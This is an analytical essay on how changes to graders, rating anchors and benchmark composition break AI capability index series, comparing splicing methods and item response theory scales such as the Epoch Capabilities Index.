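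Developers train harder in some areas than in others. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argues that competition among the makers of open models is most concentrated on currently popular benchmarks, and that public benchmarks tend to be easier to overfit. Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, also sees especially large potential gains in coding, because there is plenty of public code to learn from and software can check the results. These are an insider's judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that adding a test to a popular index can speed up progress on that test, because developers start to train for it.

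Scores on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index can rise at different rates. In the seven weeks before version 5.0, the best score rose by about a third of a logit on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and hardly at all on GDP.pdf. Version 5.0 then moved weight from GDP.pdf to tests in which models use tools. If AI keeps improving faster at agent work than at other work, the index will rise faster than it would have with the old weights. The steeper slope would help readers judge how quickly AI is getting better at agent work, but it would not mean that AI as a whole is progressing faster.

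## Changes to graders, test software and rating anchors

A test can produce different scores even when its name and questions stay the same. Maintainers change the software that puts the questions to the model, the grader that scores the replies, and the reference point that anchors the ratings, sometimes without giving the index a new version number.

### Replacing the graders

In version 4.1.1 of its index, in August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three grading models with GPT-5.6 Luna because Luna agreed closely with human graders. The previous graders were GPT-4o for Humanity's Last Exam, a Qwen model for AA-LCR, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for AA-Omniscience. The patch also updated the grader for τ³-Banking, which had wrongly failed some agents that recovered from problems. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points on the index, far more than most models.

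These four tests made up 44% of the index, so Muse Spark must have gained about 6 percentage points on them on average. A new grader can easily affect models unequally. On AA-Omniscience, for example, the grader sorts replies into correct, incorrect, partly correct and not attempted, and a grader that classifies vague replies differently will most affect models that give many of them.

Until version 4.2, SciCode failed any program that ran for more than 60 seconds, even if its output was right. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. It also corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys in AA-LCR. AA-LCR makes up 5% of the index, so those corrections could raise a model's index score by at most 0.8 points.

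The point that Claude Opus 5.5 gained around the time of the November CritPt regrading may be mostly due to rounding. Regrading one attempt out of 200 can move the index by 0.05 points, which is enough to turn a 58 into a 59 if the unrounded score was just below 58.5.

Maintainers can't always choose when to change graders. Twice during version 4.0, Artificial Analysis had to replace a grader because Google was retiring the model. The company's list of tests now includes Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as Terminal-Bench 4.0 but updated checking software.

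### Three ways to score MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the test software. The maintainers ran the same models through three programs that all used the same MMLU questions:

- **The original program**, from the test's creators, compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The most likely letter counts as the answer, even if the model would have preferred to write something else.
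- **HELM**, from Stanford, takes the model's most likely next word or symbol out of its whole vocabulary. If that isn't the right letter, the model gets no credit.
- **The Harness**, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. The leaderboard used this one.

The prompts also differed slightly. The Harness, for instance, left out the line that named the subject.

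| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked first with the Harness and third with the other two programs. The choice of program also affects measured growth. GPT-NeoX-20B and LLaMA-65B came out about a year apart, and the gain from the first to the second is 37.4 points with the original program but 15.5 with the Harness. The Harness gave LLaMA-65B a lower score than the original program did and GPT-NeoX-20B a higher one, so adding a fixed number of points to one program's scores could not convert them into the other's.

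EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. The leaderboard averaged four tests at the time, so a 14.8-point change in LLaMA-65B's MMLU score changed its average by 3.7 points, even though the list of tests stayed the same.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard with standard prompts because published MMLU scores were still hard to compare. Artificial Analysis warns that its GDP.pdf scores are not directly comparable with those of Surge AI, the test's creator, because the two companies feed in the documents differently and use different judges.

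### Correct mathematics answers marked wrong

Grading mathematics automatically takes three steps, and the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard made mistakes at each. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the software first looked for a fixed closing sentence that contained the answer, so a model that wrote "So it's 1/9" got no credit. The software then had to turn the answer into a mathematical expression, and it failed on matrices, intervals and percentages. Finally, it compared the result with the answer key and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

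Users had noticed the low scores months earlier. invalid-access (2024) pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM Leaderboard 2?* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72. When SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* about another low score, the maintainers replied that both models ignored the answer format shown in the worked examples.

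Hugging Face fixed the problem with a program called Math-Verify, which required changing three lines of code. Models were then credited with an average of 61 more correct answers out of 1,324 problems, which raised their scores by an average of 4.66 points. The gains were very uneven. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old software couldn't read. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but many models lower down rose by 200 places or more.

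A model whose MATH score rose from 20 to 40 would have gained 3.3 points on the six-test average, about four times the typical gain of 0.8. If newer models boxed their answers more often, the old software also made progress look slower than it was.

Most of these corrections give credit for answers that graders had wrongly rejected, so they tend to raise scores. Fixing an earlier bug had the same effect. In *About GSM8K Scores*, Weyaxi noticed that some scores were rising sharply, and the maintainers explained that a bug had lowered the results of about 150 models. If a frontier series keeps each score as first published, some grader repairs will therefore appear as growth in capability.

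### How an Elo rating becomes index points

On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A's work beats model B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of comparisons. Because only the differences matter, the maintainers have to choose one rating, called the anchor, and fix its value.

GDPval-AA has had several scales in 2026. On 3 June, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Later that month, it set human performance at 1000, and the same models received 1638 and 1531. Since September, the anchor has been DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600. The top rating was 1890 in early June, 1818 after the first reset, and 1866 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models released in November. Comparing these top ratings without accounting for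 the changes of scale would suggest that AI had become slightly worse at professional work.

In June, Opus 4.8 fell by 252 points and GPT-5.5 by 238. A change of anchor alone would have moved both models by the same amount, so the 14-point difference must come from other changes made at the same time, such as new judges and a higher limit on how many turns a model could take, or from chance.

AA-Briefcase, whose anchor is GPT-5.5 at medium effort with a rating of 1000, enters the index through the formula

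component score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where the clamp keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a weight of 15%, the component makes these contributions:

| Rating | Component score | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or lower | 0% | 0 |
| 1000 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 1100 | 30% | 4.5 |
| 1811 | 65.6% | 9.8 |
| 2500 or higher | 100% | 15 |

If the company moved the anchor from 1000 to 1100, every rating would rise by 100 points. This would add 100/2000, or 5 percentage points, to the component and 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points to the index. Gaps between models would stay the same except at the ends of the scale. A model rated 450, for example, would gain only 0.375 index points, because the first 50 rating points would bring it up to the floor.

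In June, GDPval-AA made up 20% of the index. If the index used the same formula for it before and after the reset, a drop of about 245 rating points would have lowered each model's index score by 2.5 points, about half of the 5 points that Opus 4.8 lost when version 4.1 came out.

The clamp also imposes a ceiling of 2500 on a rating that has no natural maximum. Unlike in ordinary saturation, each extra rating point adds the same amount to the index until the rating reaches 2500, after which further points add nothing. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* has a rating of 1811, so the component can still add about 5 points to the index. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has a rating of 1653. If the top rating kept rising at the pace since then, it would take more than a year and a half to reach the ceiling. Artificial Analysis has said it may change the formula's reference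 values as models improve, which would prevent saturation but rebase the component again.

### Why the index freezes ratings

The published ratings can change even when the anchor stays the same. Artificial Analysis estimates all the ratings together from all the comparisons, so a new model's results can shift the ratings of older ones. To keep old index scores steady, the index uses the AA-Briefcase rating that a model had when it was added. The rating on the company's website can change later, which is one reason Raschka copies the official totals instead of recalculating them from the published components.

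The drawback of freezing ratings is that models added at different times are rated by slightly different calculations. The effect is usually small. If an older model's current rating has drifted 30 points below its frozen one, the index overstates its score by 0.2 points. A change of anchor is a larger risk. If the maintainers raised the scale by 100 points but left the old frozen ratings alone, the next model would score 0.75 points higher without being any more capable, and the frontier series would show that as progress. They therefore have to update all the frozen ratings together, as Artificial Analysis did for GDPval-AA during version 4.0.

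Changing the rating method can also change the gaps between models. In September, Artificial Analysis switched both tests to Crowd-BT, a method that allows for judges who sometimes prefer the worse submission. If a model wins 64% of comparisons, the ordinary formula gives it a lead of 100 points. But if the judges pick the wrong winner 10% of the time, the model would have won 67.5% with error-free judging, which corresponds to a lead of 127 points. In AA-Briefcase, the extra 27 points are worth 0.2 points on the index. The company reports that the new method largely preserved the order of the models.

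### Comparing the shifts with yearly growth

The top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by roughly 25 points a year under version 4.0. For several changes, the table shows how long growth at this rate would take to move a score by the same amount. The last row uses the scores Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 before and after the September revisions.

| Change | Index points | Equivalent growth |
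|---|---|---|
| New graders in version 4.1.1, most models | less than 1 | less than 15 days |
| New graders in version 4.1.1, Muse Spark 1.2 | +2.7 | 39 days |
| Anchor moved by 100 points, weight of 15% | 0.75 | 11 days |
| Versions 4.1.1 to 4.3, Claude Opus 5 | −12 | 175 days |

Over a full year, then, most regrading adds little error, and replacing tests matters far more. Regrading matters more over short periods. For example, the single point that appeared alongside the CritPt regrading accounts for 17 of the 122 points a year in version 5.0's rate.

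The Hugging Face leaderboard was more sensitive to grader changes because it had fewer tests and slower growth. The top score on its second version rose by about 13 points a year. Math-Verify raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which equals about three weeks of that growth, and a gain of 3.3 points equals about three months.

### When regrading every model is enough

If only the grading has changed and the maintainers have kept every model's answers, they can regrade the whole series and remove the break. The growth rate may still change, but if the new grader is more accurate, the new rate is a better estimate. Artificial Analysis applied version 4.1.1 to all its published results, but anyone who combines those results with scores copied before August will still have a break in the series. Raschka's practice of recording the date of each snapshot is therefore a sensible precaution.

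Regrading saved answers is not enough when a change affects how a model does the work. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the turn limit on GDPval-AA from 100 to 250. Nobody can tell what a model stopped at turn 100 would have done next, so evaluators have to run it again. That costs money and is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model. METR faced a similar problem when it moved its tests to new software. It later also corrected a regularisation setting in its statistical fit.

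Some scoring methods also don't work for every model. The original MMLU program uses the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters, and developers of closed models don't always reveal these. A series that includes such models has to use written answers throughout or mix two kinds of score.

Even a complete regrading can leave a bias if the grader favours the style of newer models. Artificial Analysis tries to limit one form of this bias in AA-Briefcase by using judges from three developers, so that no single company's model decides every comparison. Checking a sample against human graders, with results for old and new models reported separately, would show whether the grader's errors change over time. An overall agreement rate would not show this, because a grader could score old models too low and new ones too high and still agree with people most of the time.

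## Joining two versions through the models scored on both

Analysts can regrade saved answers to remove a break in the scores caused only by a change in grading. This doesn't work when the tests change, because there are no saved answers from models that never took the new tests. Analysts then have to join the two versions using models scored on both, and the measured growth rate depends on which of those models they use and how they convert the scores.

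### Three conversion formulas

Suppose an overlap model scores o on the old version and n on the new one, and a newer model scores x on the new version only. A ratio splice multiplies the newer model's score:

old-scale score = x × o/n

A difference splice adds a constant:

old-scale score = x + (o − n)

Linear equating needs several overlap models. It places the newer model as many standard deviations above or below their mean on the old version as it is on the new one:

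old-scale score = ō + (sₒ/sₙ)(x − n̄)

Here ō and n̄ are the overlap models' mean scores on the old and new versions, and sₒ and sₙ are the standard deviations of those scores.

On a graph of old scores against new ones, each formula is a straight line. The ratio line passes through zero, the difference line has a slope of 1, and linear equating takes its slope from the data. With one overlap model, the ratio and difference methods give the same result at that model's score and differ by (o − n)(x − n)/n elsewhere, where o and n are the overlap model's old and new scores and x is the new score being converted. The choice between them therefore matters less when the overlap model is close to the frontier.

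All three lines slope upwards, so none of them can reverse the order of two models. Real changes of tests often do.

### Price indices, exams and processors

The ratio splice is standard in consumer price indices. Statistical offices update the basket of goods they track because people change what they buy. They price the old and new baskets in one shared period, then multiply the old basket's price growth up to that period by the new basket's growth after it. This is called chain-linking, and the shared period serves the same purpose as a model scored on both versions of a test. The main international reference is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025).

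American Libraries' *Beyond Inflation Data* lists chain drift among the manual's topics. Chain drift is an error that builds up as links are added. For example, a household splits its spending equally between coffee and bread every week. One week the price of coffee halves, so the index falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The next week coffee doubles to its old price, so that week's link is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The chained index is now 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which means 12.5% inflation, although both prices are the same as at the start.

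The difference splice and linear equating come from education, where exam boards need to compare students who took different versions of a test. Kolen (2025) explains that raw scores aren't enough for this, because a rise in the average from one year to the next could come from an easier test or from better students.

The simplest solution in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test makers, is for one group to take both tests. Overlap models, which are scored on both versions, are such a group. In another design, two groups take different tests that share some questions, much as two versions of an AI index can share some components.

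Pearson's *Formula for Equating* uses the linear method to carry a pass mark over to a new exam. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to statistical software for equating, also covers mean equating and equipercentile equating. Mean equating applies the difference splice to group averages. Equipercentile equating matches scores with the same percentile rank, so the conversion can be a curve, but it needs far more test-takers than there are overlap models.

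Linking two tests is easier with AI models than with students in one respect, because a model with fixed weights performs the same way whichever test comes first. A person may get tired or learn something between two exams, so careful designs vary the order. However, exam boards equate tests that they built to the same plan and at nearly the same difficulty, while maintainers of AI benchmarks change the difficulty on purpose, and often the subject matter too.

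Processor benchmarks have also been joined across versions. The industry consortium SPEC has replaced its benchmarks several times since 1989, and Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* uses scaling factors to join them into one chart of processor speed. A ratio suits SPEC scores because they measure how many times faster a machine runs a set of programs than a reference machine does, and speed has a true zero and no ceiling. A ratio suits an AI index less well, because the index stops at 100 and its zero depends on the tests in it.

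### The June 2026 break

Version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index lowered every model in the table below, by very different amounts.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | 1.09 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | 1.09 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | 1.24 | 11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 55 | 44 | 1.25 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 1.26 | 11 |
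| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | 1.29 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | 1.18 | 8 |

Five of the older scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published less than seven weeks before the change. The other two, for Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3, come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a copy of the ranking dated 7 June. The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.1.

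Rounding explains little of the range. Given the rounded scores, GPT-5.5's ratio could be anywhere from 1.07 to 1.11, and MiMo's from 1.26 to 1.31.

The new weights probably explain part of it. According to Artificial Analysis' version history, the agent category rose from 25% to 34% of the index, while the general category fell from 25% to 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored higher than GPT-5.5 on factual recall (33 to 20 on AA-Omniscience) but lower on the index's terminal tasks (54% to 61%). The new version therefore gave less weight to the kind of test on which Gemini was stronger. DeepSeek V4 Pro also went from 2 points behind Kimi K2.6 to 1 point ahead, which no splice using a single formula can reproduce.

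The choice of linking model can more than double the measured growth. The top score was 61 on version 4.0 on 31 May and 66 on version 4.1.1 on 3 September. Using the ratio between GPT-5.5's scores on the two versions converts the September score to 72 on the version 4.0 scale, which implies growth of about 42 points a year. Using MiMo's ratio converts it to 85, which implies about 92 points a year.

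Claude Fable 5 provides a check on these conversions, because it scored 60 on version 4.1 and, judging by its lead at launch, about 65 on version 4.0.

| Conversion of Fable 5's score of 60 | Estimate for version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Difference, through GPT-5.5 | 65 |
| Ratio, through GPT-5.5 | 65.5 |
| Difference, through Kimi K2.6 | 71 |
| Ratio, through Kimi K2.6 | 75.3 |
| Linear equating, all seven models | 63.5 |
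| Linear equating, without Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 74.2 |

Both conversions through GPT-5.5 come out almost exactly right, and both through Kimi are much too high. For a frontier series, then, another frontier model is the better link, and it matters more than the formula. (Fable 5 is only one model, and its older score is itself an inference.)

Linear equating uses all the models, but seven are too few to give a stable slope. With all seven, one point on version 4.1 corresponds to 0.57 points on version 4.0, and this slope mostly reflects the gap between the two leaders, both strong agent models, and the other five. Without the leaders, one point corresponds to 1.22, but that slope depends on five models whose version 4.1 scores are all within 4 points of one another.

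The same data can produce a kind of chain drift. Suppose the maintainers went back to the version 4.0 tests, and an analyst joined the first break through GPT-5.5 and the second through Kimi K2.6. A score of 60 would become 55 at the first join and 69 at the second, although the tests and the model were the same as at the start. If the analyst used differences instead of ratios, the final score would be 66. Using one model for both joins would avoid the error, but in a long series that model eventually becomes too old to serve as the next link.

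### From September 2026 back to version 3

The top score on version 4.3 was 53, and three joins connect it to the score of 73 from December 2025. Each join in this table uses an OpenAI model that was scored on both versions.

| Join | Overlap model | Older score | Newer score | 53 converted by ratio | 53 converted by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 to 4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 66.5 | 65 |
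| 4.1 to 4.0 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | 72.6 | 70 |
| 4.0 to 3.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | 106.0 | 93 |

Sol's score of 59 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and its score of 47 comes from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3. GPT-5.2's score of 73 comes from *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, and its score of 50 comes from The Decoder's report on version 4.0.

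The difference method adds the gains measured within each version. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 10 points on version 4.0, Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 4 on version 4.1, and GPT-6 Astra beat Sol by 6 on version 4.3. These gains total 20 points, and adding them to 73 gives 93. The ratio method multiplies the score ratios for the same three steps, 60/50 × 59/55 × 53/47, which gives 1.45, or a rise of 45%.

The table below shows the growth this implies over nine months. The last row shows another option, a difference splice on logits, in which the analyst converts every score to a logit, adds the differences, and converts the result back to a score.

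| Method | September top score | Change from 73 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splice | 53 | −20 | −27 |
| Ratio | 106 | +33 | +44 |
| Difference | 93 | +20 | +27 |
| Difference in logits | 86 | +13 | +17 |

The unspliced figure has the wrong sign, because the later model did better in all three comparisons above. The other three rows all show capability rising, but the fastest rate is two and a half times the slowest.

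The ratio method's result of 106 can't predict Astra's score on version 3.0, because the maximum score is 100. It is better understood as a growth index, like a price index with December 2025 set to 100 and September 2026 at 145. The difference method exceeds 100 a little later, reaching 104 when continued through Claude Opus 5.5 to November's top score of 65. The logit method never exceeds 100, but it treats an average of many tests as one test with a single logistic curve.

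The ratio method also preserves the percentage change between two scores, while the difference method preserves the change in points. If the analyst converts the December score to the version 4.3 scale instead, the ratio method gives 36.5, so the rise is still 45% but is 16.5 points rather than 33. The difference method gives 33, so the rise is still 20 points but is 61% rather than 27%. A percentage from a difference splice, or a number of points from a ratio splice, therefore means little unless the analyst names the base version.

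Small discrepancies between the published scores also change the result. Later reports give GPT-5.2 a score of 51 on version 4.0, which is probably a better match for GPT-5.5's April score. With 51, the chain ends at 92 by differences and 104 by ratios. Sol's score was 61 by early September, after the August regrading. Combining that 61 with GPT-5.5's June score gives 95 and 110 instead of 93 and 106, because the regrading of an unchanged model is counted as progress.

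A chain of Anthropic models gives a somewhat lower answer. It starts with Claude Fable 5.1, which shared the score of 53 with Astra in September, and runs through Claude Fable 5 (60 and 50), Claude Opus 4.8 (61 and 56) and Claude Opus 4.5 (70 and 49). The result is 89 by differences and 99 by ratios. The two companies' difference results are only 4 points apart, which suggests that the difference method is fairly reliable for frontier models.

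Links through weaker models spread the results much further. The scores at the version 4.3 join show why.

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 1.20 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 1.26 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 1.31 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | 1.34 | 13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 1.62 | 16 |

Weaker models lost more. If the versions were joined through MiMo here and in June, and through Gemini 3 Pro in January (73 and 48), the September top score would be 106 using differences and 167 using ratios.

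Linear equating works well for this join overall. Its line has a slope of 0.78 and reproduces all five older scores to within a point. Yet it would convert both leaders' September score of 53 to 63, when Astra had just scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and Fable 5.1 had scored 66. The line is about right on average, but 2 points too high for Astra and 3 points too low for Fable 5.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an August update of the earlier model, shows the same problem at lower scores. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a blog on AI, recorded scores of 53 for it and 52 for Luna in August. Their scores then fell to 36 and 38, which reversed their order.

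Linear equating is useless at the January join. The three leading models scored 73, 73 and 70 on version 3.0 and 50, 48 and 49 on version 4.0, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly zero. The formula still returns a slope of 1.73, because the slope depends only on the spread of the scores and not on whether the same models did well on both versions.

Scores from a single version provide a check that needs no splice. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis compared GPT-5.5, which scored 60, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 35 and which it named as the leading proprietary model of a year earlier. The rise of 25 points in about a year is close to the 27 points a year from the difference method. Part of the agreement may be luck, because the periods overlap by only a few months and the tests differ. Still, the comparison suggests that 44 points a year is too high an estimate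 of growth in index points.

### Why so few old models have new scores

Better joins between versions would need more models scored on both, across a wider range of ability, and the index has few such models. In early November 2026, only 15 of the 87 models that Raschka had matched to Artificial Analysis pages had version 5.0 totals. Raschka's gallery keeps the version 4.3.2 totals in separate fields, so it can supply at most 15 pairs of scores for joining versions 4.3.2 and 5.0.

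Evaluators can't run some old models on new tests because the developers have retired them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview shared the top score in December 2025, and Google retired it while version 4.0 was still in use. Anyone who didn't test it before then has lost one of the two best links to version 3.0.

When an older model is still available, the cost of running it on a new version is an obstacle. Running GPT-5.2 on the whole index cost $1,294 on version 3.0 and $2,322 on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis reports that the average cost per task rose from $3.26 on version 4.3 to $6.24 on version 5.0 for GPT-6 Astra, and from $7.63 to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. A company that sells comparisons of current models has little reason to pay that much to test models its customers no longer use.

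Other old scores exist only as estimates. Raschka's gallery, *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, records the estimate that an Artificial Analysis page gives when an independent test is still pending. In the October 2026 copy, many older models have a total but lack some or all of the category scores. Three small models, with 8 billion, 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, all have a total of 4.8 and a score in only one of the four categories. Matching totals for models of such different sizes suggest estimates or a floor effect rather than three full test runs. If an estimate was calculated from a model's score on an earlier version, it already contains a splice, so using it to build another would be circular.

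The missing models also differ from the ones that remain, because maintainers first rescore recent, strong models, which tend to lose the least when the tests get harder. GLM-4.7, an open model from December 2025, scored 42 at the launch of version 4.0 and had a total of 17.4 in the October gallery. Converting the 42 to the new scale through GPT-5.5 and Sol gives 25 by the difference method and 31 by the ratio method. Linear equating with the models in the two tables above gives 1, because it extends both lines far below the scores used to calculate them. The 17.4 may be an estimate, since three of the model's four category scores are missing. If it is roughly right, splices through frontier models make older and weaker models look too strong on the new scale, and so understate how far AI has come since those models were released.

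Outsiders who want to splice the versions themselves also have trouble finding the old scores. A blogger who writes as datamager had to recover earlier leaderboards from the Internet Archive because Artificial Analysis no longer displays them. The blogger found that one version change moved scores by 30% on average and by 50% for the worst-affected model. If the scores fell by those amounts, the ratio of old to new scores would be 1.43 for a typical model and 2 for the worst-affected one.

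Globaia dropped the index because version 5 covered only the newest models, and now charts Epoch AI's index, which runs from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fitted scales like Epoch AI's use all the shared results together instead of depending on one model at each join, but they still need some models to have been scored on both old and new tests.

The most direct remedy is for maintainers to rerun a fixed panel of older models whenever they change the tests, as METR did when it re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. Open-weight models are good candidates because their developers can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. But a panel of only open models would link the two versions poorly at the frontier, since the best closed models lost far fewer points than open ones in June. The panel would also need some closed models, and maintainers would have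 to run the new tests on those before their developers retire them.

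## Estimating one ability scale across all tests and versions

Item response theory (IRT) uses every available score on every test at once, whereas a splice joins two versions of an index through a few models scored on both. IRT comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

### The formula

Ho and colleagues assume that an AI model's score on a benchmark follows

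score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic response curve, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which can differ between benchmarks. A steep slope means that scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of ability, as they do when the questions are all about equally hard. Mixing easy and hard questions makes the slope shallower.

The calculation uses only benchmark scores, without release dates, training compute figures or opinions about which tests are hard. If it gives newer models higher abilities, that result comes from the scores rather than from an assumption that newer models are better.

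### Two tests and three models

In this invented example, only the middle model has taken both tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | |
| Middle | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| New | | 73.1% |

Suppose both slopes are 1, and set the difficulty of the easy test to 0. Old scores 0 logits on the easy test, so its ability is 0. Middle scores 2 logits on the same test, so its ability is 2. Middle scores −1 logit on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1 logit above Middle's ability, or 3. New scores 1 logit on the hard test, so its ability is 4. New is therefore 4 logits ahead of Old, although the two never took the same test.

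If an index had switched from the easy test to the hard one between the releases of Middle and New, its top score would have fallen from 88 to 73, even though the best ability on the fitted scale rose from 2 to 4.

If a third test is added and New scores 11.9% on it, or −2 logits, that test gets a difficulty of 6 and all three abilities stay the same. A composite index that averaged the hard test and the third test would instead have lowered New's score from 73 to 42.5.

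The comparison depends on Middle. Without Middle's score on the hard test, an analyst could raise New's ability and the hard test's difficulty by the same amount, however large, and the formula would still match every score.

Even with Middle's two scores, the slope of the hard test is a guess. If it is 2 instead of 1, the test's difficulty becomes 2.5 and New's ability becomes 3, which halves New's lead over Middle. Both slopes fit the four scores perfectly. Running Old on the hard test would help decide between them, because the formula predicts a score of 4.7% with a slope of 1 and 0.7% with a slope of 2. On a test with 200 questions, those scores are about nine correct answers and one.

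### Fitting real scores and fixing the scale

No set of values matches all of the hundreds of real scores. Ho and colleagues start every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then takes a few seconds to adjust them all together, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores determine neither the scale's zero point nor the size of its unit. The unit is arbitrary because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. An analyst therefore has to fix two values, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Fixing the abilities of two models would work equally well.

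The paper's data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues included models released up to 17 November 2025 and left out any with three or fewer scores. They estimated 253 values from these data. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, such as GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. Other scores came from outside sources, which often tested different models in different ways.

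### How well the scale holds up

The fitted values explain an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits about as well as the logistic curve. The choice between them matters most near the top of a test, where the logistic curve turns a small gain in score into a large gain in ability.

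Ho and colleagues checked the combined scale against an outside measure, METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85. The same test gave 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, so the combined scale predicts time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. However, the combined scale and time horizons both rise with release date, so some of the agreement would appear between any two measures of improving models.

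To find out how much the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks, they refitted the scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A different selection of tests could therefore change measured growth by about a fifth. This check probably understates the effect of a real version change, because maintainers remove the easiest tests, rather than a random selection, and add tests of new kinds of work.

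A second check separated benchmarks that leading developers cite in their own publications from those they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the cited ones, which is about eleven weeks of progress at the rate the paper estimates. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The distances between models on a scale can also change while their order stays the same. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a similar fit to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the price trend by 0.49 log points a year. That is two thirds of the main estimate, a fall of 0.73 log points a year. A capability trend may be less sensitive than a price trend, but it also depends on the distances between models, so a stable ranking is weak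 evidence for a stable growth rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to a collection of scores that Epoch AI keeps updating. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from old ones such as GSM8K to recent tests of agents, and reports scores for 264 models. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because Epoch AI has few results for them and considers the estimates too noisy.

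Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest score attainable given the benchmark's known errors counts as 1. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its three lower tiers, so a raw score of 40% there becomes 40/57, or 70%. If a model has scores on both versions, only its score on the corrected one counts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two benchmarks to show what the slope does. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

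| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

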